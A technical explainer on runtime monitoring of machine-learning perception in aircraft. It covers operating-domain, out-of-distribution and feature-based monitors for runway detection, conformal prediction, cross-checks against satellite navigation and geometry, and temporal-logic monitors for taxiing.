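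The planner that proposes recovery manoeuvres does not need to be trusted if a trusted checker verifies each proposal before the aircraft depends on it. If the planner later fails to find a new route, the aircraft follows the last route that passed the check, which still leads to a safe end state. Hobbs and colleagues note that even a neural network could generate the proposals. The approach still needs an accurate model of the aircraft and a safe place for the route to end.

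Repeated switching can itself be a hazard. The mathematical proof holds however often control changes hands, but its model leaves out actuator wear, the time equipment needs to restart, and passengers being thrown about by alternating commands. If the taxiing aircraft returned to its network as soon as it was a centimetre inside the threshold, a drift of 0.5 m/s would trip the monitor again after 0.02 s. Designers can require a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away. With half a metre between the two thresholds, the same drift would take one second. They can also latch the recovery function, so that it keeps control until a separate condition is met or a person resets the system. Latching stops the alternation but makes a false alarm more disruptive. F3269-21 requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during switching and recommends that they prevent rapid alternation.

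The last fallback is often a pilot, and F3269-21 explicitly allows a person to act as a recovery function. In one of its examples, an automatic fallback protects against a machine-learning autopilot first, and the pilot can then disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. Another example, on ground-collision avoidance, treats the pilot as the untrusted component, because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. Both descriptions are fair, but they are hard to reconcile with the requirement that a recovery function's output be ready when the monitor selects it.

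In the taxiing example, whether a pilot can fill the role depends on how fast the aircraft is drifting. An aircraft 3 m from the edge and drifting at 0.5 m/s leaves the pavement in 6 s. Detection takes 0.5 s and braking takes 4 s, which leaves the pilot 1.5 s to react. At a drift of 0.1 m/s, the pilot would have more than 25 s to react.

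## How can a monitor tell when a perception network is likely to be wrong?

A perception network's monitor has to check the network's output without knowing the correct answer, because the network itself supplies the aircraft's state. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that correct answers are often unavailable at run time. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of error, such as a change in the statistics of the inputs.

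A monitor can sometimes check a perception network's answer against an independent one from other sensors. Otherwise, it has to look for indirect signs of error. No simple rule can settle whether an answer is right, because a box drawn around a taxiway by mistake can have a plausible size and shape. A conventional program is rarely available for comparison, and Dario and colleagues point out that rules about individual values inside the network would mean little to a safety engineer.

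### Conditions, familiarity and model error

Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds according to what they look for:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions for which it was designed.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that this particular network is getting this particular input wrong. It reads the network's internal values or its output.

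The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right. Listing that set would require knowing the correct answer for every possible image, so an OMS monitor can only estimate whether an image belongs to it.

The test case is runway detection, the first step in landing by camera. A network draws a box around the runway, and later steps find the runway's corners inside the box and calculate the aircraft's position from them. The operational design domain (ODD) requires a normal approach in clear daylight to a fully visible runway with standard markings. The following invented cases show how the three sets of inputs overlap.

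| Image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Network right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approach, ordinary runway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal approach, but the network boxes a taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unusually pale desert airport, runway found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unusually pale desert airport, runway missed | Yes | No | No |
| Aircraft banked slightly beyond the limit, runway found | No | Yes | Yes |
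| Fog hides the runway | No | No | No |

Only the last column matters for safety, and the other two predict it imperfectly. A perfect ODD monitor would needlessly reject the banked-aircraft image and accept the taxiway image, which the network gets wrong. A perfect OOD monitor would reject both desert images, although the network is right about one of them.

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD in their diagram, which is partly a simplification. Developers are supposed to collect training data that represents the ODD, but only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in LARD, the dataset Dario and colleagues used, met it, and they discarded the rest. A network can also work outside its ODD. In *LARD 2.0*, which describes a successor to that dataset, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on runways inside the ODD, and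 it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways just outside it.

Published papers often use "out-of-distribution" for any method that detects something odd, including methods that read a network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify methods that read internal values as OMS monitors, because an odd internal value may come from a strange image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. They also argue that such monitors should be judged by whether they catch the network's errors, since a monitor can spot unfamiliar images well and still miss most mistakes.

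### Checking the operating conditions

The ODD monitor in the runway study is a set of range checks on six numbers, which satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply in flight.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° below horizontal |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way |
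| Pitch | Level to 8° nose-down |
| Yaw | Up to 10° either way |

If any number is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the network runs. For example, it rejects an image from an aircraft two miles out on a 3° path if the aircraft is banked at 12°, however clear the picture is. Engineers can verify checks like these as they would any other simple software.

It is harder to show that the limits are right. Bougacha and colleagues defined the landing approach differently for the same task, allowing vertical path angles from 1.8° to 5.2° and up to 30° of roll at distances beyond 4.5 km. An aircraft banked at 20° and 5 km from the runway can be inside their ODD but is outside the one Dario and colleagues used.

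A monitor may also check less than the ODD requires. The ODD in the runway study excludes fog and rain, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor checks only position and attitude and accepts a foggy image taken from a permitted position and attitude. Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* lists lighting, rain, snow, fog, altitude and geographical limits as possible ODD parameters. A monitor needs a trustworthy measurement of each parameter it enforces. The German Aerospace Center has flown an ODD monitor, and *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) reports that the results indicate a benefit for performance and safety.

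### Checking likeness to the training images

An image contains too many pixel values for a monitor to learn directly which combinations are normal. The OOD monitor in the runway study reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues adapted this method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025).

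For each property, the developers fit a beta distribution to the values found in the training images. This is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with density

f(x) = xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b)

The numbers a and b set the curve's shape, and B(a, b) scales the area under it to 1. The developers then choose a quantile, such as 1%, and mark the most extreme values as unfamiliar. If brightness had a = b = 2, for example, 1% of the distribution would lie below 0.059 and another 1% above 0.941. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four properties is outside its accepted range.

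This method is quick and easy to inspect, but it discards almost all the information in the image. For example, turning an image upside down leaves all four numbers almost unchanged. Checking the properties one at a time also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The method can detect a change in appearance, such as glare or sensor noise, but not new content, such as construction vehicles on the runway. Detecting new content requires a monitor that can interpret images, which usually means another learned component. Dario and colleagues chose the simple version to illustrate the principle.

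### Checking the network's internal features

Their OMS monitor is a box-abstraction monitor. As a network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, often called features. The monitor compares the features behind a new detection with those behind earlier correct ones. Developers build it in three steps:

1. They run the network on the training images and record the features in the last layer before the output for each detection.
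2. They keep only the features of correct detections.
3. They divide these into groups and enclose each group in a box, which runs from the lowest to the highest value of every feature.

In flight, the monitor accepts a detection if its features fall inside any of the boxes, which takes very little time to check. Suppose there are only two features, and one group of correct detections has values from 2 to 5 for the first and from 0 to 1 for the second. A new detection with features (4, 0.5) is inside this group's box. One with features (4, 3) is outside, so the monitor rejects it unless another box contains it. Using several boxes avoids accepting detections that fall in the empty space between groups, although each box can still include corners where no correct detection fell.

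The monitor compares features of the network's detections, so it has nothing to compare if the network misses the runway and detects nothing else.

Valentin and colleagues built an OMS monitor whose decisions are easier to explain. Their network locates the four corners of a runway. They broke its internal features down into 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms, and used at most eight of them to describe each small patch of an image. Atoms that appeared about equally often in images from a flight simulator, Google Earth and two satellite map services counted as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings. Atoms concentrated in one or two of these sources counted as style, such as colour or texture. The monitor then estimates the probability that the image is within the model's scope:

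p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Each a is 1 if that atom is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights β cannot be negative, so an atom can only count in favour of accepting the image. An image without recognisable runway features is rejected by default because b cannot be positive.

In one version, training left only 34 atoms with non-zero weights, 78% of them content atoms. This version reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means it scores an acceptable image above an unacceptable one 96% of the time. However, the unacceptable images were crops that left out all four runway corners, so the test shows only that the monitor can recognise a missing runway. Valentin and colleagues note that even an error of just over two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, and their network's average error on test images was 4.4 pixels.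 They did not test whether the monitor catches errors this small.

A newer method, from *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), controls false alarms more carefully by comparing the features of each detected object only with those of known objects of similar size and similar contact with the image border. This bounds the false-alarm rate, or how often the monitor rejects familiar objects, for each object size. Such bounds would be useful on an approach, where the runway grows from a few pixels to much of the picture. The method reached AUROCs of 0.915 to 0.975 on standard sets of everyday and driving images. It does not bound how often the monitor accepts unfamiliar objects.

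### Why confidence scores are not enough

Most networks already produce a number that looks like a measure of reliability. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest monitor rejects an answer if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold. With two possible answers and raw scores of 4 and 1, the softmax function gives the first answer a confidence of 95%. Doubling both scores raises this to 99.8% without changing the answer. The confidence depends on how far apart training has pushed the scores, and it may not match how often the network is right. The confidences also have to add up to 1 even when the image shows something that is not among the possible answers.

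Object detectors usually calculate confidence by multiplying two scores, one for whether a box contains any object and one for the type of object. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that this product often over- or underestimates the true uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee.

Developers can train a network to give a better estimate of its own error. Airbus researchers led a study, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), that added a component to an existing runway network to predict how far each runway corner is likely to be from its estimated place in the image. The team then adjusted these predictions using separate images. On data similar to the training set, the predicted uncertainty closely matched the actual errors.

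On a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, the network failed in several frames, but the predicted uncertainty did not consistently increase. The added component had learned the typical size of the network's errors in familiar conditions, which did not include fog. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a navigation system using these estimates would give too much weight to bad camera positions. A wrong position with low predicted uncertainty can do more harm than no position, because it can pull the combined position estimate away from what the other sensors measure.

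### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any trained network and assumes no particular distribution of errors. Zouzou and colleagues applied it to the boxes that a network draws around runways in images. The next step of the landing system needs the whole runway inside the box, so they enlarged the boxes, aiming to contain all of it at least 70% of the time.

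They began with calibration images for which the true box was known. For each side, they measured how far the true box extended beyond the predicted one. The permitted failure rate, α = 0.3, had to cover all four sides, so each side was allowed a quarter of it, or 7.5%. With n calibration images, the margin for a side is the k-th smallest of its measured errors, where

k = ⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 images, k is 926. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 926th error is at most 7.5%. Four sides at 7.5% each give a total failure rate of at most 30%.

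In the tests, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway 73.9% to 77.1% of the time, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or scaled with the box. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side, on boxes roughly 200 pixels across. Without enlargement, the two detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure, which only requires the predicted box to overlap the true one enough. When the measure also required the box to contain the whole runway, they scored about 1. Enlarging the boxes raised those scores to between 53 and 57.

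A 70% target still allows three failures in ten. A stricter target needs more calibration data. Because k cannot be larger than n, the formula requires at least 4/α − 1 images, or 3,999 for a failure rate of one in a thousand. With that minimum, the margin for each side equals the largest error in the calibration set, so a single bad detection can make every box much larger.

To use conformal prediction as a monitor, developers need sets that grow when the network is uncertain. The monitor can then reject an answer whose set is too large to be useful. Adding the same margin to every box doesn't identify the images on which the network is wrong.

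The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Successive frames from one landing fit this assumption poorly, because they show nearly the same scene and tend to share the same errors. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over all images. If 10% of images are taken at dawn, coverage of 45% at dawn and 95% at other times still averages 90%.

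Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured how often conformal prediction sets contain the truth when the calibration and test images are not exchangeable. Their network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph. They calibrated it on computer-generated images and tested it on photographs of a physical model. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the truth 80.4% of the time under soft lighting and 66.0% under a harsh lamp. With a target of 70%, the figures were 10.4% and 1.5%.

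The method sometimes produces an empty set because no position fits all the constraints. This can serve as an alarm, but it misses many failures. With the 90% target, the method produced a non-empty set that left out the true position for 8.0% of the images under soft lighting and 18.1% under the harsh lamp. At the lower targets, this share reached 43.5%.

Chenni and colleagues largely fixed the problem by using another network to make the calibration images look like the photographs while keeping the spacecraft in the same place. With the 90% target, coverage rose to between 92% and 94%, and silent failures fell to about 3%. But the sets became much larger. In their example images, the typical region around each point grew from a radius of about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The fix also doesn't restore the guarantee, because coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − α − d, where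 d is the difference between the distributions of error scores on calibration images and on real ones, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Developers can't measure d without labelled real images, which they lack.

Runway detectors have a similar problem. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator, and it worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the four other sources they tried. A guarantee calibrated in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in another simulator or with a real camera.

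### Measuring what a monitor achieves

Monitors can fail by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all n test images:

- Safety gain (SG) = images where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer / n
- Residual hazard (RH) = images where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer / n
- Availability cost (AC) = images where the network is right and the monitor rejects the answer / n

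Safety gain (SG) and residual hazard (RH) add up to the network's error rate, while safety gain and availability cost (AC) add up to the share of images the monitor rejects. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore RH / (1 − SG − AC). This is the error rate among the answers that the rest of the aircraft uses, and it can stay high even when the residual hazard falls. For example, a monitor that rejects half of all images at random halves the residual hazard, but the answers it accepts are no more reliable than before.

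### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small detector suited to real-time use, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. They counted the network as wrong on any image with a false box or a missed runway.

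By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The reported recall of 0.781 implies at least 21.9%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. The last two columns of the table follow from the reported results.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
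| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard by almost half, to 10.5%, but they also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of the images. Most of the reduction came from rejecting so many images. Rejecting the same share of images at random, 40.8%, would have cut the residual hazard to 12.0%. The answers that passed all three monitors were wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the network alone.

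The OMS monitor was the most useful of the three. The network was wrong on 38% of the images that this monitor rejected, nearly twice its overall error rate. For the ODD and OOD monitors, the figures were 22% and 21%, hardly better than rejecting images at random. When the OOD monitor was added to the other two, another 13% of images were rejected, but the accepted answers were no more reliable.

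Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain of 9.7% is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%. Three monitors that caught errors independently of one another would have reached about 10.2%. The result therefore shows that the monitors don't all catch the same errors, but it is weak evidence that each one catches a particular kind.

The test set may make the ODD monitor look worse than it is, because about a fifth of the images were outside the ODD, whereas an aircraft flying normal approaches should rarely be. In service the monitor would reject far fewer images, though it would also catch fewer errors. The OOD monitor's rejection rate is harder to justify. If it applied the 1% cut-off that Dario and colleagues give as an example at both ends of four properties, it should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training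 set. It rejected 19.1%, which suggests that 22 runways were too few to represent the variety of the other 79.

Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors and a small network for illustration, so more capable versions of each might perform much better.

### Corrupted images

A second experiment altered the same test images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. The table shows some of the results for the OOD and OMS monitors, each used alone.

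| Corruption and severity (1–3) | Network wrong | Residual hazard with OOD | Availability cost with OOD | Images rejected by OOD | Residual hazard with OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 100% | 40.1% |
| Defocus blur, 2 | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 100% | 32.7% |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 28.0% |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 76.9% |
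| Fog, 2 | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 78.6% | 20.4% |
| Frosted blur, 2 | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% | 32.6% |

The OOD monitor reached a residual hazard of zero in six of the fifteen conditions, but in all six it rejected between 99.8% and 100% of the images, leaving almost none of the network's answers to use. It detected that the images were corrupted but did not separate the network's correct answers from its wrong ones.

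Dario and colleagues consider these rejections acceptable because such corruption is rare. That is reasonable for severe noise, where the network is wrong on 82% of the images. But with mild noise the network is right on 68%, and the monitor rejects nearly all of those correct answers too. Bad conditions also tend to last. Fog that is rare across a year of flights can still make the function unavailable for an entire approach, when the crew or the fallback may depend on it most.

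The OOD monitor failed in the opposite way on frosted blur. At medium severity, the network's error rate nearly doubled, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about the same share as with uncorrupted images. This blur evidently damaged the details the network depends on while leaving the four measured properties within their normal ranges.

The OMS monitor performed badly on noisy images. At the highest severity it rejected only 13% of the images, and the network was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 82% of the whole set. The network was more likely to be right on the images the monitor rejected than on those it accepted. Noise may have made the network miss the runway altogether, leaving the monitor with no detection to check. More generally, Dario and colleagues attribute the problem to the monitor's dependence on the network's internal features, which makes it sensitive to whatever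 disturbs the network.

### When the monitor is itself learned

Many of these monitors use limits derived from data, and some are neural networks themselves, so they may fail on the same inputs as the network they check. Critics can fairly object that adding such a monitor only moves the assurance problem from one learned component to another.

One option is to use written rules wherever possible, such as the range checks on position and attitude, but these work only for conditions that the aircraft can measure. Even an ODD monitor need not be rule-based. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a method that learns to predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

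Simple statistics make a monitor easier to check. The OOD monitor in the runway study learns only two parameters for each of its four properties, so a reviewer can plot the curves and check every cut-off, which is impossible for a network with millions of weights. However, the frosted-blur result shows that a completely transparent monitor can still miss the problem. Reviewers can verify that the program compares brightness with the intended limits, but they still need test data to show that those limits catch the network's errors.

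Dario and colleagues also arrange their monitors in series. The ODD check runs first, then the OOD check, then the network, and finally the OMS check. The system uses an answer only if all three monitors accept it, so a learned monitor can never reverse a rejection by a rule. A poor monitor may reject more correct answers, but it cannot let through an error that the others would have stopped. The earlier checks also reject many of the corrupted images that the OMS monitor handles badly.

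Adding a learned monitor is therefore safe, but designers who use its measured safety gain to justify a less reliable network need evidence that the gain will hold in service. They also need to know which errors pass every check. For example, a foggy image can satisfy the position and attitude limits, have ordinary brightness and contrast, and produce features similar to those of a correct detection. In the experiment with moderate fog, 5.0% of all images produced errors that passed both the OOD and OMS monitors, and the ODD monitor could not have rejected any of these images for being foggy.

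## How can a network's output be checked against independent information?

Monitors that examine only the image and the network can all accept a foggy image that the network gets wrong. A satellite navigation receiver works equally well in fog, so comparing the position it reports with the network's estimate can expose the error. A check is generally more useful the less it shares with the component it checks. A network's confidence score comes from the same image, weights and training data as its answer, so whatever corrupts the answer can corrupt the score too. A second network has different weights but often learns from the same images. Another kind of sensor, or a law of motion, adds information that the network did not have.

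### Comparing two estimates of position

In the taxiing example, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A satellite receiver and a surveyed map of the runway can provide a second estimate. The monitor subtracts one estimate from the other for the same instant and compares the difference, called the residual, with a threshold.

Both estimates have ordinary errors, so the residual is rarely zero. Suppose the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the receiver's 0.4 m, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation of the residual is then

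σ = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m

Let T be the threshold, and let b be a constant extra error in the network's estimate. The monitor's two failure rates are

false-alarm rate = 2(1 − Φ(T/σ))

miss rate = Φ((T − b)/σ) − Φ((−T − b)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table assumes one check per second.

| Threshold | False alarms per check | Average time between false alarms | Misses a 1 m error | Misses a 2 m error | Misses a 3 m error |
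|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 4.6% | 22 seconds | 50% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 1.5 m | 0.27% | 6 minutes | 84% | 16% | 0.13% |
| 2.0 m | 0.006% | 4.4 hours | 98% | 50% | 2.3% |

None of these thresholds is good enough for Boeing's 1.5 m limit. The tightest one stops the aircraft every 22 seconds, and the loosest misses half of all 2 m errors. Repeating the check helps if the errors change from one second to the next. With the 1.5 m threshold, the chance of missing a 2 m error three times in a row would then be 0.4%. But satellite errors can last for minutes, in which case the second and third checks add little.

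More accurate sensors help far more than a better threshold. If both standard deviations were half as large, a threshold of 1 m would give a false alarm every 4.4 hours and miss a 2 m error 0.003% of the time. But with a receiver whose standard deviation is 2 m, a threshold of three standard deviations would be about 6 m, nearly the distance between Boeing's limit and the 8 m mark.

Developers therefore need good error figures for both sources, which they can't get by comparing the sources with each other. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for precision approaches, supplies the aircraft's true path and the exact runway geometry, so developers can measure visual errors against a reference independent of the navigation system under test.

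A large residual doesn't show which source is wrong. A third source, such as inertial sensors, can identify the faulty one for a short time, until its own errors build up. If both sources have the same error, the residual stays small. This could happen if developers labelled the training images with positions from a satellite receiver that was always 1 m out, because the network would learn the receiver's error.

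Satellite signals may also be unavailable. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) proposes a backup that compares the camera's view with views drawn from an airport map, and tracks the aircraft's position and the uncertainty in that position. This would replace a lost satellite position, but it would be a weaker check on a network that uses the same camera.

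Detect-and-avoid systems, which keep drones clear of other aircraft, already make this kind of comparison. Airliners broadcast their positions over a radio system called ADS-B, but a broadcast can be wrong or fake, so a drone may manoeuvre automatically in response to one only after confirming it with a second sensor. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues list the limits from the standard DO-365B in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*. The two range measurements must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles (463 m) and the altitudes to within 200 ft, and the drone must repeat the check every ten seconds.

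The standard also has an error budget like the one above. Its six terms include 185 m for each aircraft's own position and 77 m for a quarter-second delay at 600 knots. The square root of the sum of all six squares is 367 m.

### Checking the geometry

Published airport data give the size and shape of every runway, and not every set of four points in an image could be the corners of that runway. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a check on this by adapting receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the method by which satellite receivers detect a faulty satellite signal. It has five steps:

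1. The network estimates the position of each runway corner in the image, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. Ordinary software finds the camera position and orientation that best fit all the corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from there.
4. It divides each mismatch by the network's uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up.
5. It rejects the estimate if the total is larger than ordinary noise would explain.

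Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain for detecting a mismatch. If the network's errors are normally distributed and as large as it predicts, the total squared mismatch, scaled by the predicted errors, exceeds a threshold x with probability e^(−x/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a threshold of 13.8 gives 0.1%.

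The check cannot detect an error that looks like a change of viewpoint. If the network moves all four corners to where they would appear from another position, the total stays small but the calculated position is wrong. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues point out in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) that the errors hardest to detect also tend to disturb the position most. The check would also pass if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions. If inertial sensors supply the orientation, only three unknowns remain and five numbers are left to reveal a mismatch, but the check then also depends on those sensors.

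Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a chosen probability even if the check has missed a fault. The system compares this bound with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for the operation. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments. The bound covers only a stated list of possible faults, because a bound that covered every fault would be infinite. If the list includes only errors in a single runway corner, the bound does not cover cases where the network finds the wrong runway.

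The check is not fully independent, because it also uses the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. A corner that is 12 pixels out counts as an error of four standard deviations if the network reports an uncertainty of 3 pixels, but only one if it reports 12. Overconfidence therefore makes a mismatch look larger, which helps the monitor catch cases where the network is confidently wrong, the failure that worried Valentin and colleagues most.

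### Consistency over time

An aircraft can't jump sideways, so its position at one moment limits where it can be the next. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s, and the network estimates that it is 2 m to the right of the centreline and pointing 10° to the right of the centreline's direction. If the aircraft holds that heading, it should be about 2.9 m to the right one second later. If the network then reports 0.5 m, the two values differ by 2.4 m, and at least one of the network's estimates must be wrong.

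*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes checking perception mainly by prediction error. The system keeps a model of its surroundings and predicts what each sensor should detect next. If the prediction error is small, the system makes a small update to the model. A large error means that a sensor, its interpretation or the model is wrong, or that something unexpected has happened.

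Their example of what goes wrong without this is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it never identified her as crossing the road.

Prediction errors reveal sudden mistakes much better than lasting ones. If the aircraft's shadow makes the network report a position 3 m too far left in every image, the estimates still change from second to second as they should, so the prediction error stays small. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car whose perception system cannot detect red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none, and no prediction error appears until it hits one. They rely on simulated driving before deployment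 to find such faults.

### Agreement between dissimilar networks

A second network is cheaper to install than a second sensor. Both networks process the same image, and a monitor accepts an answer only if the two outputs agree within a tolerance. Torens and colleagues cite a runway-sign classifier in which a monitor developed to assurance level C supervises two dissimilar components developed to level D.

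Two networks can both fail on the same image because some scenes are hard for any network to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it naive to assume that failures are independent and conclude that two networks that each fail on one image in 10,000 would both fail on only one in 100 million. Nobody can feasibly run enough tests to show that such rare failures are independent, which limits the risk reduction that designers can claim.

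Comparing two networks' outputs helps catch errors that only one of them makes, since two wrong networks pass the check only if their answers are similar. The comparison is least useful when one cause, such as an unfamiliar shadow, pushes both answers in the same direction.

### Turning rules into monitors

Many checks concern how long something lasts. A heading error of 12° for half a second may be a glitch, but if it lasts, the aircraft is heading for the grass. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, wanted an alarm when a large heading error persists for about ten seconds. Temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time, can express the rule as

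□(|he| > 10° → ◇[0,9 s] |he| ≤ 8°)

The heading error is written he, □ means "at all times", and ◇[0,9 s] means "at some moment in the next nine seconds". So whenever the heading error exceeds 10°, it must fall to 8° or less within nine seconds. Because the two angles differ, hovering just below 10° doesn't count as a recovery. The monitor starts a timer when the error passes 10° and raises the alarm if the timer runs out before the error has fallen to 8°.

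The rule has two weaknesses in this form. At 5 m/s with a heading error of 10°, the aircraft takes nine seconds to drift 7.8 m, but the braking example left only about five seconds to detect the problem and decide. The heading error also comes from the network, so if the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, its output satisfies the rule even as the aircraft leaves the runway. The same formula would be an independent check if it used a heading from inertial sensors.

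Several tools turn such rules into working monitors. R2U2, which He and colleagues used, typically evaluates temporal formulas once or ten times a second. It can also detect an aircraft weaving from side to side by analysing the frequencies in a signal.

RTLola and Copilot instead treat each measurement as a stream of values and define new streams from old ones. For example, RTLola expresses the ten-second limit for ADS-B by counting the validated positions in the last ten seconds and raising an alarm if there are none. Before flight, it calculates how much memory each stream needs and rejects circular definitions. Copilot, which NASA uses on experimental drones and rovers, produces C code that also runs in a fixed amount of memory.

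### The centreline study

Rules need limits, and engineers may not know which ones matter for a particular network. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes finding them with a statistical tool called SYSAI. The tool runs the taxiing system in a flight simulator, fits a model to the results, and uses the model to choose the next runs, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. Each run takes about three minutes, so choosing them carefully saves a lot of time. R2U2 then enforces the limits while the aircraft taxis.

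| What the simulations showed | What the monitor enforces |
|---|---|
| Success depends on the aircraft's starting offset and heading | Both must lie inside a region fitted to the safe runs |
| The network learned from images taken at 9 am and does badly in darker light or when the aircraft casts a shadow | The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Network 1 is better overall, but dirt on certain parts of the lens defeats it | If dirt appears there, network 2 takes over |
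| Network 2 is more accurate at negative offsets and network 1 at large positive ones | The offset determines which network steers |

The researchers had found that a dark spot of dirt was harmless in most of the image but dangerous near the horizon and close to the front wheel. Their monitor therefore finds spots with a simple conventional program and compares their positions with a map of the dangerous regions. Without this analysis, the monitor would have to shut the system down for any spot, which would raise many false alarms.

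Other rules are weaker. The permitted period ends at 14:30, but the success rate starts to fall after 14:00. The last rule in the table chooses a network according to the aircraft's offset, which the networks themselves estimate. He and Schumann add a navigation source such as satellite positioning, but treat its measurements as unverified. Their monitor also selects between the two networks without comparing their outputs.

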